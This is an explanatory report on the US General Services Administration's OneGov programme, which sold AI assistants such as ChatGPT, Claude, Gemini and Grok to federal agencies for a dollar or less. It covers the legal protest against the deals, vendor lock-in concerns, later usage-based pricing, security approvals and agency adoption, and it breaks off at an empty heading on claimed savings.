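# OneGov: the US government's discounted AI deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

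## What OneGov is and what the AI companies offered

OneGov is a purchasing programme of the US General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that negotiates shared contracts for the rest of the federal government. GSA launched it in April 2025 so that technology companies would deal with one large customer instead of dozens of separate ones. That August, the leading AI companies began using it to sell their models to agencies for $1 or less. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year of ChatGPT or Claude, Google charged $0.47 for Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed with Grok at $0.42. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched to discounted pricing based on use, while Google and xAI still charged less than a dollar.

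These prices are unrelated to what the service costs to run. They made AI tools available to millions of federal employees in about a year. The deals did not settle what agencies would pay once they relied on the tools, or what the government and the companies would demand of each other.

### GSA, the schedule and the resellers

Central buying is GSA's original job. Wakeman reported in *GSA's centralization push is a return to its roots* (2026) that the agency's acting acquisition chief likens the current drive to the mission set out 77 years earlier by the Hoover Commission, a post-war inquiry into government organisation.

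GSA's main instrument is the Multiple Award Schedule. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes it as a long-term, government-wide contract through which agencies buy commercial goods and services from pre-approved vendors. A vendor settles prices and terms with GSA once, and any agency can then order on those terms without negotiating a contract from scratch, though no agency is required to buy anything.

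Many software makers do not sell through the schedule themselves. A reseller such as Carahsoft holds the schedule contract, lists the maker's products on it and takes the orders, often adding services such as installation or compliance help. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that Laura Stanton, the acting acquisition chief, described the drawback at a webinar in August 2026. Resellers were "each negotiating independently with agencies", she said, which left the government with duplicate purchases, differing terms and less leverage. GSA's programme site, *OneGov IT*, adds that agencies often pay different rates for identical products. It cites GSA's own spending data but does not give the size of the gap. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, so even a small gap would be expensive.

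GSA responded by negotiating directly with the manufacturers. It announced OneGov on 29 April 2025, promising standard terms and prices, starting with software. Two executive orders supported the move. One, from March 2025, consolidated federal procurement in GSA and, as FedScoop reported, put the agency in charge of government-wide IT contracts. The other, from April, was Executive Order 14271, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025). Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that this order directed agencies to adopt cheaper contracting practices closer to those of private business.

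Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) found in May that GSA had launched OneGov without a strategy document and was still writing one. Google had already cut the price of Workspace, its office software, by 71% for a limited period. FedScoop reported that in May Adobe took 70% off its document tools and Salesforce took 90% off the messaging service Slack. MeriTalk also counts Oracle among the early sellers.

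GSA calls its first offers "limited-time offers" and says it deliberately ran many of them through resellers as a transition. In late November 2026, it was still sending buyers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to a reseller.

### The policy behind the AI deals

GSA justified the AI offers with two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. M-25-22 covers how they buy it and replaced M-24-18.

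The new memoranda changed the emphasis of federal AI policy more than its mechanisms. Under M-24-10, agencies had to apply safeguards, such as testing and impact assessments, to AI that affected people's rights or safety, with partly separate rules for each. In M-25-21, OMB merged the two groups into a single "high-impact" category, kept agencies' existing chief AI officers, and pressed agencies to remove obstacles to adoption. In M-25-22, which covers purchasing, OMB kept the earlier concern about dependence on one vendor and added a preference for American products. GSA later cited M-25-22 in support of offers that critics say create such dependence.

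America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, went further on access. It called for agencies, as far as practicable, to give frontier language models, the most capable ones available, and training to every employee whose work could benefit. GSA would run a procurement "toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models. The plan also said that government AI should be AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas", a passage quoted in FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. President Trump issued a separate order against "woke AI" at the same time.

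### August 2025

The AI deals followed within weeks. On 5 August GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule, which let agencies order them but did not yet cut the price to $1. The next day, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, at $1 per agency. OpenAI's offer was for the executive branch. On 12 August Anthropic matched the price and included Congress and the courts as well. Google undercut both on 21 August with Gemini for Government at $0.47. The differences in price can hardly have mattered to any buyer, because each agency was charged a single fee whatever its size and however many people used the product.

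Josh Gruenbaum and Michael Rigas were the public faces of these deals. Gruenbaum had been commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, GSA's purchasing arm, since January 2025. Rigas was GSA's acting administrator and had replaced Stephen Ehikian, who launched OneGov. Both had left those posts by the time the first offers ran out. Gruenbaum left in April 2026, as Federal News Network's *Gruenbaum leaving as GSA FAS commissioner* (2026) reported, and Stanton, the deputy, became acting commissioner. Edward Forst was GSA's administrator by then.

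Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's price was $1 per agency or $1 per user. The GSA announcement of 12 August 2025 gives it as $1 per agency, and *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a buyer's guide from Anthropic's reseller Carahsoft, gives a price per organisation. GSA's May 2026 listing, *OneGov Agreements* (2026), gives "$1 per User", as do two later press reports, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). A department with 100,000 users would pay $1 at the per-agency price and $100,000 at the per-user price.

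The first price was almost certainly per agency, since the two documents closest to the sale both give it that way. The May 2026 listing says "per user", but it still showed the original end date of 10 August 2026, so it cannot be referring to a later, more expensive extension. "Per user" is most likely a labelling error on GSA's site, which is also where Will got the terms of the extension.

Carahsoft's guide limits the $1 offer to Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, and leaves out Opus, the largest. GSA's announcement had promised access to Anthropic's "frontier models" and did not mention this restriction.

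### Security approval

Cloud services with a price on the schedule also need security approval before an agency can use them. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks each service against common standards so that each agency doesn't have to do the whole review itself. Its levels (Low, Moderate and High) reflect how much damage a breach could do. High covers the most sensitive unclassified material, and Carahsoft's guide gives law-enforcement data and financial records as examples. Each agency must then issue its own "authority to operate" before using the product.

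FedRAMP approval can take a long time, and FedScoop noted in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited. GSA's rule allows for this by accepting services that are still "in the process" of authorisation. Anthropic's original $1 offer included both Claude for Government, which had FedRAMP High authorisation, and the commercial Claude for Enterprise. In October 2026, more than a year later, the commercial version was still awaiting approval at the Moderate level, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026).

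### The offers and their current terms

GSA posts the current terms on its purchasing page, *Buy SI*, which it last updated on 25 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI. The page was still titled "Buy AI" in February 2026. GSA has since replaced "AI" with "SI" nearly throughout, and an agency's chief AI officer is now a "Chief SI Officer", but the products are the same kinds of assistant as before.

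In the table, "tokens" are the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, by which companies measure and bill model use. The terms for Microsoft and Amazon come from GSA's longer OneGov IT list as it stood in August 2026, because the November page lists neither offer.

| Company | Product | Opening price and date | Who may buy | Current price and end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year, 6 August 2025 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments (at first, the federal executive branch only) | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
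| Anthropic | Claude | $1 per agency for up to a year, 12 August 2025 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments (at first, the three federal branches) | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for a year, 21 August 2025 | All federal agencies | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | Grok | $0.42 per agency, September 2025 | All federal agencies | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
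| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency, 19 November 2025 | All federal agencies | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Free for the first year, September 2025 | Federal agencies | Free for the first year; end dates vary |
| Amazon | Cloud credits | Up to $1 billion across all agencies, 7 August 2025 | Federal agencies | Same terms until 31 December 2028 |
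| Meta | Llama | Free to download, September 2025 | Federal agencies | On neither GSA list |

Perplexity made the cheapest of the paid offers. Its research tool answers questions with citations and runs on models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. GSA (2025) presented the agreement as its first directly with a vendor, an approach OneGov had promised from the start. Agencies can order the tool on GSA's shopping site.

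Microsoft offered a free year of Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, as part of a much larger package. The package also included 20% off the Azure cloud service and 70% off the cost of moving from Microsoft's G3 licence to the more expensive G5. An agency that took all of it would end up with a bigger software contract. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of potential savings of $3 billion in the first year, a figure that GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA's OneGov Strategy Simplifies AI Buying for Agencies* repeats. The estimate is Microsoft's own and covers the whole package, not just Copilot.

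Amazon offered agencies credits rather than a chatbot, according to GSA's list. GSA (2025) said the deal could save up to $1 billion on cloud services, modernisation and training. The credits help agencies move their systems onto Amazon's servers, where they can also run other companies' models, including Claude.

Meta's deal is the least clear. Meta already let anyone download Llama without charge, so there was little to discount, though the news article *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* describes the deal as discounted access to Meta's open-source models. An agency using Llama pays for the computers that run it or pays a cloud company to run it.

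OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements now end later than Google's, xAI's and Perplexity's prices, which all run out in February or March 2027. In December 2025, GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* told vendors that the agency wanted offers to last until at least 30 September 2027, and ideally for the rest of the current administration. The one-year AI offers from that August fell well short of this. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in autumn 2026 meet it, and Anthropic's runs to January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Both also cover state and local governments. Google has relied on a series of short extensions. Its $0.47 price lapsed on 15 November 2026, and three days later *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported another extension.

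## OpenAI's one-dollar offer and the question of dependence

OpenAI made the first $1 offer, so the dispute over what agencies would later pay began with it. By the time the offer ended on 30 September 2026, a competitor had challenged it, a procurement scholar had warned that it would leave agencies dependent, and OpenAI had agreed to a new price based on use.

### What the dollar bought

In January 2025, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. The August offer was for ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA announced that, besides the year's access, each participating agency would get introductory training, a user community for its staff, and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models.

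In *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, the reseller Carahsoft describes the $1 product as "Core" ChatGPT Enterprise and lists several extras that cost more. One was a pack of credits for advanced features, which agencies could buy after the first 60 days. The "unlimited" allowance for those 60 days was actually 100 million credits. Other extras were a dedicated OpenAI manager with round-the-clock support, and training programmes from the consultancies Slalom and BCG. The price of the extras depended on the number of users, so a large department that wanted all of them would have paid far more than a dollar.

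Carahsoft also set one end date for all subscriptions, so an agency that ordered in August 2025 got more than 13 months, while one that ordered in June 2026 got less than four. Agencies could add users without paying more because Carahsoft waived the "true-up", the periodic count that software sellers use to bill for new users. Subscriptions did not renew automatically, which protected agencies from a surprise bill but meant they would lose the service unless they placed a new order. Carahsoft's guide gave no price for a new order.

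### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI tools, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 15 August 2025 to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears companies' complaints about federal contracts. Ask Sage had its own sales to protect, since it sold to the same agencies through the same reseller.

Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* sets out the allegations and includes comments from Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force. Ask Sage argued that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, requires agencies to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. Comparable AI tools usually cost $20 to $35 per user per month,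 according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025). The allegation about price was probably the weakest, because rules on reasonable prices exist mainly to stop the government from paying too much, and Chaillan accepted that the government could negotiate volume discounts.

The security allegation was stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. Ask Sage said ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal authorisation, and that agencies could not lawfully use it for sensitive unclassified information. OpenAI was not on FedRAMP's list of authorised services at the time, whereas Anthropic's offer included Claude for Government, which already had approval. Ask Sage also said neither company's product met the export-control rules for defence technology.

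Its remaining complaints were about competition. GSA had promised to deal directly with manufacturers but had gone through Carahsoft, and Ask Sage argued that a $1 price would discourage open competition in later years. Chaillan said the one-year deals came with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Other critics later developed this allegation.

GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025 without judging any of these allegations. Its decision, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), explains that the $1 offer was a change to an existing contract. ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's schedule contract since June 2024, more than a year before GSA publicised the listing, so GSA and Carahsoft only had to revise the price list to create the offer. GAO reviews contract awards, but it generally treats changes to existing contracts as "contract administration", which is outside its remit.

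There is an exception for changes so large that they go beyond the scope of the original contract, since the government should normally open such work to competition. Ask Sage tried to use this exception, but GAO replied that only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract could make that argument, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Ask Sage had argued that it competed directly with OpenAI because both sold through the same contract, but GAO took this as confirmation that Ask Sage was a supplier. GAO used nearly the same words about Anthropic in a second ruling, also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

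Chaillan blamed "exploitative loopholes" in a statement quoted in Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*. The rulings do leave a gap, because a rival that sells through a reseller cannot protest when GSA reprices a competitor's product on that reseller's contract. The reseller takes the orders, so it has little reason to protest.

### Tillipman's warning

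In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, made the fullest case against the pricing. She compares the offers to loss leaders, products that a shop sells below cost to bring in customers.

The term for this in procurement law is "buying-in" (FAR section 3.501). A company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, through expensive changes to the contract or inflated prices on the next one. The FAR does not ban low offers, but contracting officers are supposed to prevent the later recovery, ideally by getting a price commitment that covers as much of the programme as practical. The $1 offers committed the companies to a price only for the discount period.

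Tillipman also argues that agencies could not find out what would follow the promotions, because most of the renewal terms were not public. Using resellers' published prices, she argues that the price increase after a promotion can be substantial. FedScoop also had trouble finding renewal terms in August 2026, the month before the offers were due to expire. According to Carahsoft's page for Google, customers would have to renew at a price per user, but the page gave no figure. Its page for Anthropic gave only an end date. FedScoop reported that OpenAI's pricing would depend on the number of users, but in Carahsoft's guide that applies only to the optional extras.

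Meanwhile, agencies would be growing dependent. Tillipman expects this to happen mostly through habit, and does not think the deals necessarily tie an agency to one product technically, as an old database might. Employees build an assistant into their routines, offices redesign tasks around it, and the agency gradually loses the in-house capacity to do the work another way. She told a webinar in August 2026 that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, and that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because moving is such a pain.

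Taking the tools away could also push staff towards unapproved ones. In a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

Dependence weakens the agency's bargaining position. Before it adopts a tool, an agency can demand favourable terms and walk away if the company refuses. A year later, the company knows that leaving would disrupt the agency's work. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote. She therefore thinks that, before they start, agencies should secure exit rights, the contract terms that let them leave without losing data or service.

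She therefore recommends that GSA get binding prices for the period after the promotion and make every company in OneGov publish its full terms, including those for renewal. She also recommends that agencies set limits on their pilot projects and track how dependent they are becoming. Later in the year, in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) counted weak exit rights and vendor dependence among the real problems that GSA's proposed contract clause addressed, although she criticised the clause as overburdened.

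Part of the industry supports more disclosure. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, called for a public list of OneGov discounts with their expiry dates and expected price rises, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). It also wanted contractors to give agencies timely estimates of renewal costs. The group published these proposals in September 2026, the month OpenAI's offer ended.

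### Microsoft's free upgrades

The best-documented precedent is a Microsoft giveaway that began in 2021. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on it in 2024, relying partly on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it.

After a series of cyberattacks, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help improve federal security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies up to a year of free access to the security features in its G5 licence, which costs nearly 60% more than the G3 licence that many federal employees had. Its consultants worked inside agencies to install the features and train staff.

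Former salespeople told ProPublica that Microsoft expected agencies to stay once they had done all this work. One manager asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying. The salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, moved to the paid G5 licence when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Microsoft's staff also urged agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, and the security companies Trellix and Proofpoint said they lost federal business.

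Microsoft disputes the motive, telling ProPublica that its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent request from the administration, that agencies had no obligation to buy, and that they kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products. These explanations do not rule out lock-in, since a customer can be satisfied with a product and still find it expensive to replace. One of ProPublica's named sources had moved to Trellix, a Microsoft competitor.

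The case, which Tillipman and other experts criticised in ProPublica's 2024 investigation, supports her account of how free products turn into paid ones. In 2026, ProPublica applied the lesson to OneGov's AI deals, advising agencies to be "wary of freebies".

OpenAI's offer differs from Microsoft's in two ways. Microsoft was adding features to software that agencies already used every day, and removing them would have meant reinstalling other security systems. A chatbot is easier to replace, at least until an agency connects it to its own data and processes. Microsoft also sent consultants, because an earlier free trial of one of its auditing tools had disappointing uptake, which suggests that a free product is not enough by itself. OpenAI's offer included basic training, but intensive help was an optional extra.

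### The case for the deals

GSA's main defence is that agencies needed to try the tools. Laura Stanton, its acting acquisition chief, said in the GSA announcement of OpenAI's renewal that agencies had wanted to test new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". This argument is reasonable because the tools' usefulness varies so much between jobs. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, as saying at an event that OneGov helped his agency "prove value". Birgit Smeltzer, head of GSA's Office of IT Products, said at the same event that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. She also acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase".

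A trial gives the government information for the next negotiation. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to base renewal prices on actual use and to explain their costs. But the companies see the same usage data, and can tell from heavy use which customers would find it hardest to leave. Agencies could also have agreed on a price for the following years before starting a trial, as Tillipman recommends.

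GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. It says agencies can choose among products and must still follow the normal ordering rules, which include getting quotes. Competition among the large AI companies is the strongest point in GSA's favour, because an agency unhappy with ChatGPT could get Gemini or Grok for less than a dollar. Small companies such as Ask Sage benefit less from this competition because they have to compete against those prices.

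Falling costs should also limit what any company can charge. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five to ten times a year. A company that tried to recover its losses by sharply raising prices for agencies would soon be competing with equally capable models at a fraction of the price.

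Lower prices for the same ability do not guarantee lower bills, though. *The Price of Progress* also found that the total cost of running benchmark tests had stayed flat or risen, partly because newer models are larger. Agencies will probably also move to better models and give them longer tasks.

### The 2026 renewal

OpenAI and GSA announced the new terms on 10 September 2026. For 27 months from 1 October, governments pay half price for the tokens they use, with no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and will provide usage estimates and spending controls. According to OpenAI's sign-up page, each agency pays for its own order, and the discount covers "eligible first-party usage", a phrase OpenAI does not define there.

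Anthropic adopted the same pricing model on 27 October, with a 40% discount. Anthropic says the discount covers its business and government products and its API, which lets an agency's own software use Claude. It estimates that the agreement will save governments $1 billion. If it measured that saving against its list prices, the estimate implies that governments will spend about $1.5 billion on Claude after the discount.

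These renewals confirm part of Tillipman's warning. The price rose from a token sum to a real cost, and agencies learned the new terms late. OpenAI's customers had 20 days' notice before the $1 price ended, and Anthropic's had four, even after an extension. Federal agencies start planning their budgets more than a year ahead, so they could not have budgeted accurately for the new prices.

So far, the renewals do not fit the definition of buying-in. They are hard to call inflated follow-on contracts, since OpenAI is charging agencies half its commercial price and an agency that stops using ChatGPT owes nothing more. The terms also run for more than two years, a longer commitment that the first offer lacked.

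But that commitment is to a percentage, so the saving depends on the list price. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's release and its summary of the agreement, notes that neither gives a price per token or identifies the list price behind the discount. The post also reports that the protections in GSA's summary include a review after one year and a "most-favored pricing" term, which normally means that no comparable customer gets a better deal. OpenAI must also give GSA data on use and savings. If GSA published that data, outsiders could see how dependent agencies had become.

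It is harder to tell whether agencies feel free to leave. Gemini and Grok still cost less than a dollar until early 2027, so an agency could avoid most of its ChatGPT bill by switching. If many agencies keep paying OpenAI anyway, they may be doing so out of habit or because ChatGPT is a better product. In late October, Bot Mutiny looked for figures on orders under the new terms and found none.

### Predicting the bill

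Wilkinson reports that, according to the research firm Gartner, the cost of paying by the token is also difficult to predict, because vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in August 2026 that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

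To illustrate the size of the change, suppose an agency has 2,000 active users who each use 5 million tokens a month, at an assumed list price of $5 per million tokens. They use 120 billion tokens a year, which cost $600,000 at list price and $300,000 after OpenAI's discount. On standard commercial terms the agency would also pay $360,000 in licence fees. The second column of figures shows what happens if 200 of the users need ten times as many tokens as the rest.

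| Terms | All 2,000 users at 5 million tokens a month | 200 of them at 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard commercial terms | $960,000 a year | $1,500,000 a year |
| OneGov from October 2026 | $300,000 a year | $570,000 a year |
| Original OneGov offer, without extras | $1 | $1 |

The agency gets a large discount in both cases, but a tenth of its staff can nearly double the bill. A federal agency is less able than a private company to accept a higher bill, even if the extra work is worth the money, because Congress gives it a fixed budget and the law forbids it to overspend. It may have to limit how much its heaviest users use the tool, though they could be the people getting the most out of it.

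## Google's Gemini offer and what agencies did with the tools

When OpenAI and Anthropic began charging for use in autumn 2026, Google kept its price at $0.47 per agency. By then GSA had made AI tools available to about 3.5 million federal employees, and several agencies reported that most of their staff used them. There was much less evidence that the tools improved the agencies' work.

### Google's terms

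According to GSA (2025), Gemini for Government includes search across an agency's own information, image and video generation, and NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user supplies. It also has ready-made agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, and employees can build their own. Khalsa (2026) adds in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a post for Carahsoft, that the minimum order is 1,000 licences and that further users are free. The price includes training and setting up a secure cloud environment, which is more help than OpenAI gave in its $1 deal.

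Google also took 20% off its cloud services and 50% off some of its fees for moving data out of them, according to GSA's August 2026 list. The cloud discount encourages agencies to build on Google's services, so Google can still earn money from an agency that pays 47 cents for Gemini. The discount on data transfer fees makes it cheaper for agencies to leave Google.

GSA originally said the offer would run through 2026, but its August 2026 list gave an end date of 30 September. Google extended the offer to 15 November. Two days after that date, GSA's website showed a second extension, to 28 February 2027. When Will asked about it, Google refused to comment and GSA did not immediately respond.

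Some agencies may keep the price for longer. Khalsa describes $0.47 as the price of the first 12 months for any agency that orders before the deadline. If that still applies, an agency that orders in February 2027 will pay only $0.47 until February 2028.

Google Workspace, which also includes Gemini, costs much more, with a OneGov price of $257.40 a year for the main version. The Department of Transportation signed a five-year Workspace contract worth $89 million, which Google and Carahsoft executives credited to the OneGov savings, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. That is about $254 a year for each of the department's 70,000 employees.

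### What security approval covers

Google's Gemini package had no FedRAMP certification of its own until 21 January 2026, and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing puts it at Class B, the Low level. GSA's announcement described Google's cloud products as authorised at FedRAMP High, and in Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, called the new platform "hyper-secure at the FedRAMP high standard". The High authorisation belonged to the cloud products underlying the package.

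A certification covers specific services in a specific configuration. Google Cloud lists the Gemini features included in the certified package. The next assessment is due in January 2027. FedRAMP counts only two agency authorisations for Gemini for Government, so few agencies seem to have relied on the new certification. An agency with more sensitive data can run Gemini in the cloud environment included in the offer. Carahsoft says this environment meets the High standard.

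The other companies signed with very different levels of approval:

- **Anthropic** had High for its government version only, and that had not changed by October 2026.
- **OpenAI** had none for ChatGPT Enterprise and received Low in early 2026.
- **Perplexity** signed in November 2025 and also had Low by early 2026.
- **xAI** was not among the three companies that FedScoop named in early 2026 as having gained Low authorisation after GSA gave AI products priority.

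Even with Low authorisation, employees with a $1 ChatGPT account could not necessarily use it on the files where they most needed help.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was the first agency to take OpenAI's offer. It made ChatGPT available to the whole department in September 2025, months before the product had its FedRAMP Low authorisation. Agencies can use a service before it is authorised if they assess it and accept the risk themselves.

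### What the companies promised about agency data

An AI company could use what employees type to train later models, which might then reveal it to other users. When OpenAI launched the $1 offer, it said that it did not train on business customers' inputs or outputs and that federal users would have the same protection. Carahsoft's guide to the Anthropic offer describes data in Claude for Enterprise as "not used for training".

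When the Pentagon adopted Gemini, Google said it would never use the Pentagon's data to train its public models. That promise covers only public models, so it leaves room for training a model that only the government would use. GSA's public entries for Grok and Perplexity include no promise about training, although the contracts may contain one. GSA later wrote its own data rules into its AI clause.

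### USAi

Agencies could use more than one company's product. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where they can test and use models from several companies.

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA built for its own staff and had given to about 1,500 of them by March 2025, according to Wired. DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led for its first four months, was shrinking the federal workforce at the time, and GSA closed 18F, its in-house digital services team. The new leaders of GSA's technology office wanted AI to do more of the government's work, and they sped up the chatbot's release.

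GSA opened USAi to other agencies for free in August 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. GSA began charging for it in September 2026, the last month of OpenAI's $1 offer. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued in October that the service was worth paying for because GSA handles the "boring work" of buying, testing and authorising the models, which he said saved each agency months.

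A shared platform also lets an agency change models without changing the system its staff use. This makes the agency less dependent on any one AI company, though more dependent on GSA.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's much larger platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 for about 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, with Gemini for Government as its first product. The Pentagon also has its own contracts with AI companies, so OneGov does not account for all of the platform's use.

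About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. By July 2026, GenAI.mil alone had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In late September, Mazol again gave the total as 1.7 million and estimated that half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

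These September figures conflict, since the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol was probably repeating the July total. By either figure, more than half of the people with access had tried it.

Gemini had a long head start on the Pentagon's GenAI platform. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join, but the military version did not go live until 31 August (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Grok arrived the same month. If people tend to stay with the first assistant they learn, as critics of the OneGov deals expect, that head start was worth far more to Google than its price suggests.

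Heavy use has also led to a shortage of computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the capacity to put AI into everything. He wants it to match the size of the model to the task, which would also cut costs.

### Access, use and results

GSA counts more than 120 orders for AI tools under OneGov, giving access to about 3.5 million employees. The civilian government employs around two million people, so the 3.5 million must include a large part of the military. The figure does not measure how many of them opened the tools.

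At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal hiring and benefits, more than 70% of staff actively use at least one language model, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). OPM offers ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Adam Starr, its chief information officer, wants to keep several so that staff can switch to the best one and vendors must "compete for our business every day".

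The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS, says about 80% of its workforce uses AI. That figure includes use of CMS Chat, the agency's own chatbot, so it does not measure use of the OneGov products alone. Patrick Newbold, the agency's chief information officer, questioned how much the number mattered. In FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026), he says CMS now starts from the outcomes it wants, and that if AI helps to meet them, "that's a good thing".

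Few agencies have published outcomes. At OPM, one employee used AI to sort thousands of pages of training material for a project to merge 119 personnel systems into one, and others used it to rewrite the software that retirement call centres use. OPM has not said how long this work would have taken without AI. In a June 2026 survey, its AI tools had a net promoter score of 17.9. This is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, on a scale from -100 to 100. The score from the director's office was 95.7, so the score from the rest of the agency was below 17.9.

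Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A measured comparison of people with and without the tool would be better evidence. Pentagon officials have described using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This saves time, but it helps Congress only if someone checks the reports.

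The broadest data come from the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Five large agencies accounted for over half of them. Of the uses with a reported stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or earlier. More than 85% of the "high-impact" uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. The lists cover all kinds of AI and rely on agencies' own reporting, so they are a rough guide to what happened under OneGov.

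The best-known failure involved Elsa, a tool from outside the programme. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released Elsa, an assistant that ran on Claude, to its staff in June 2025. The next month, CNN reported claims by FDA employees that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. One employee said that anything they did not have time to double-check was unreliable. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The health department dismissed some of CNN's sources as people who had never used the current version.

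The FDA expanded its use of AI despite Elsa's early errors. In December 2025 it said that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa, and it gave employees AI agents for longer tasks. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so Elsa's early error rate is a poor guide to current products. Still, the case shows why a high rate of use isn't enough to establish that a tool works well.

### The claimed $1.4 billion in savings

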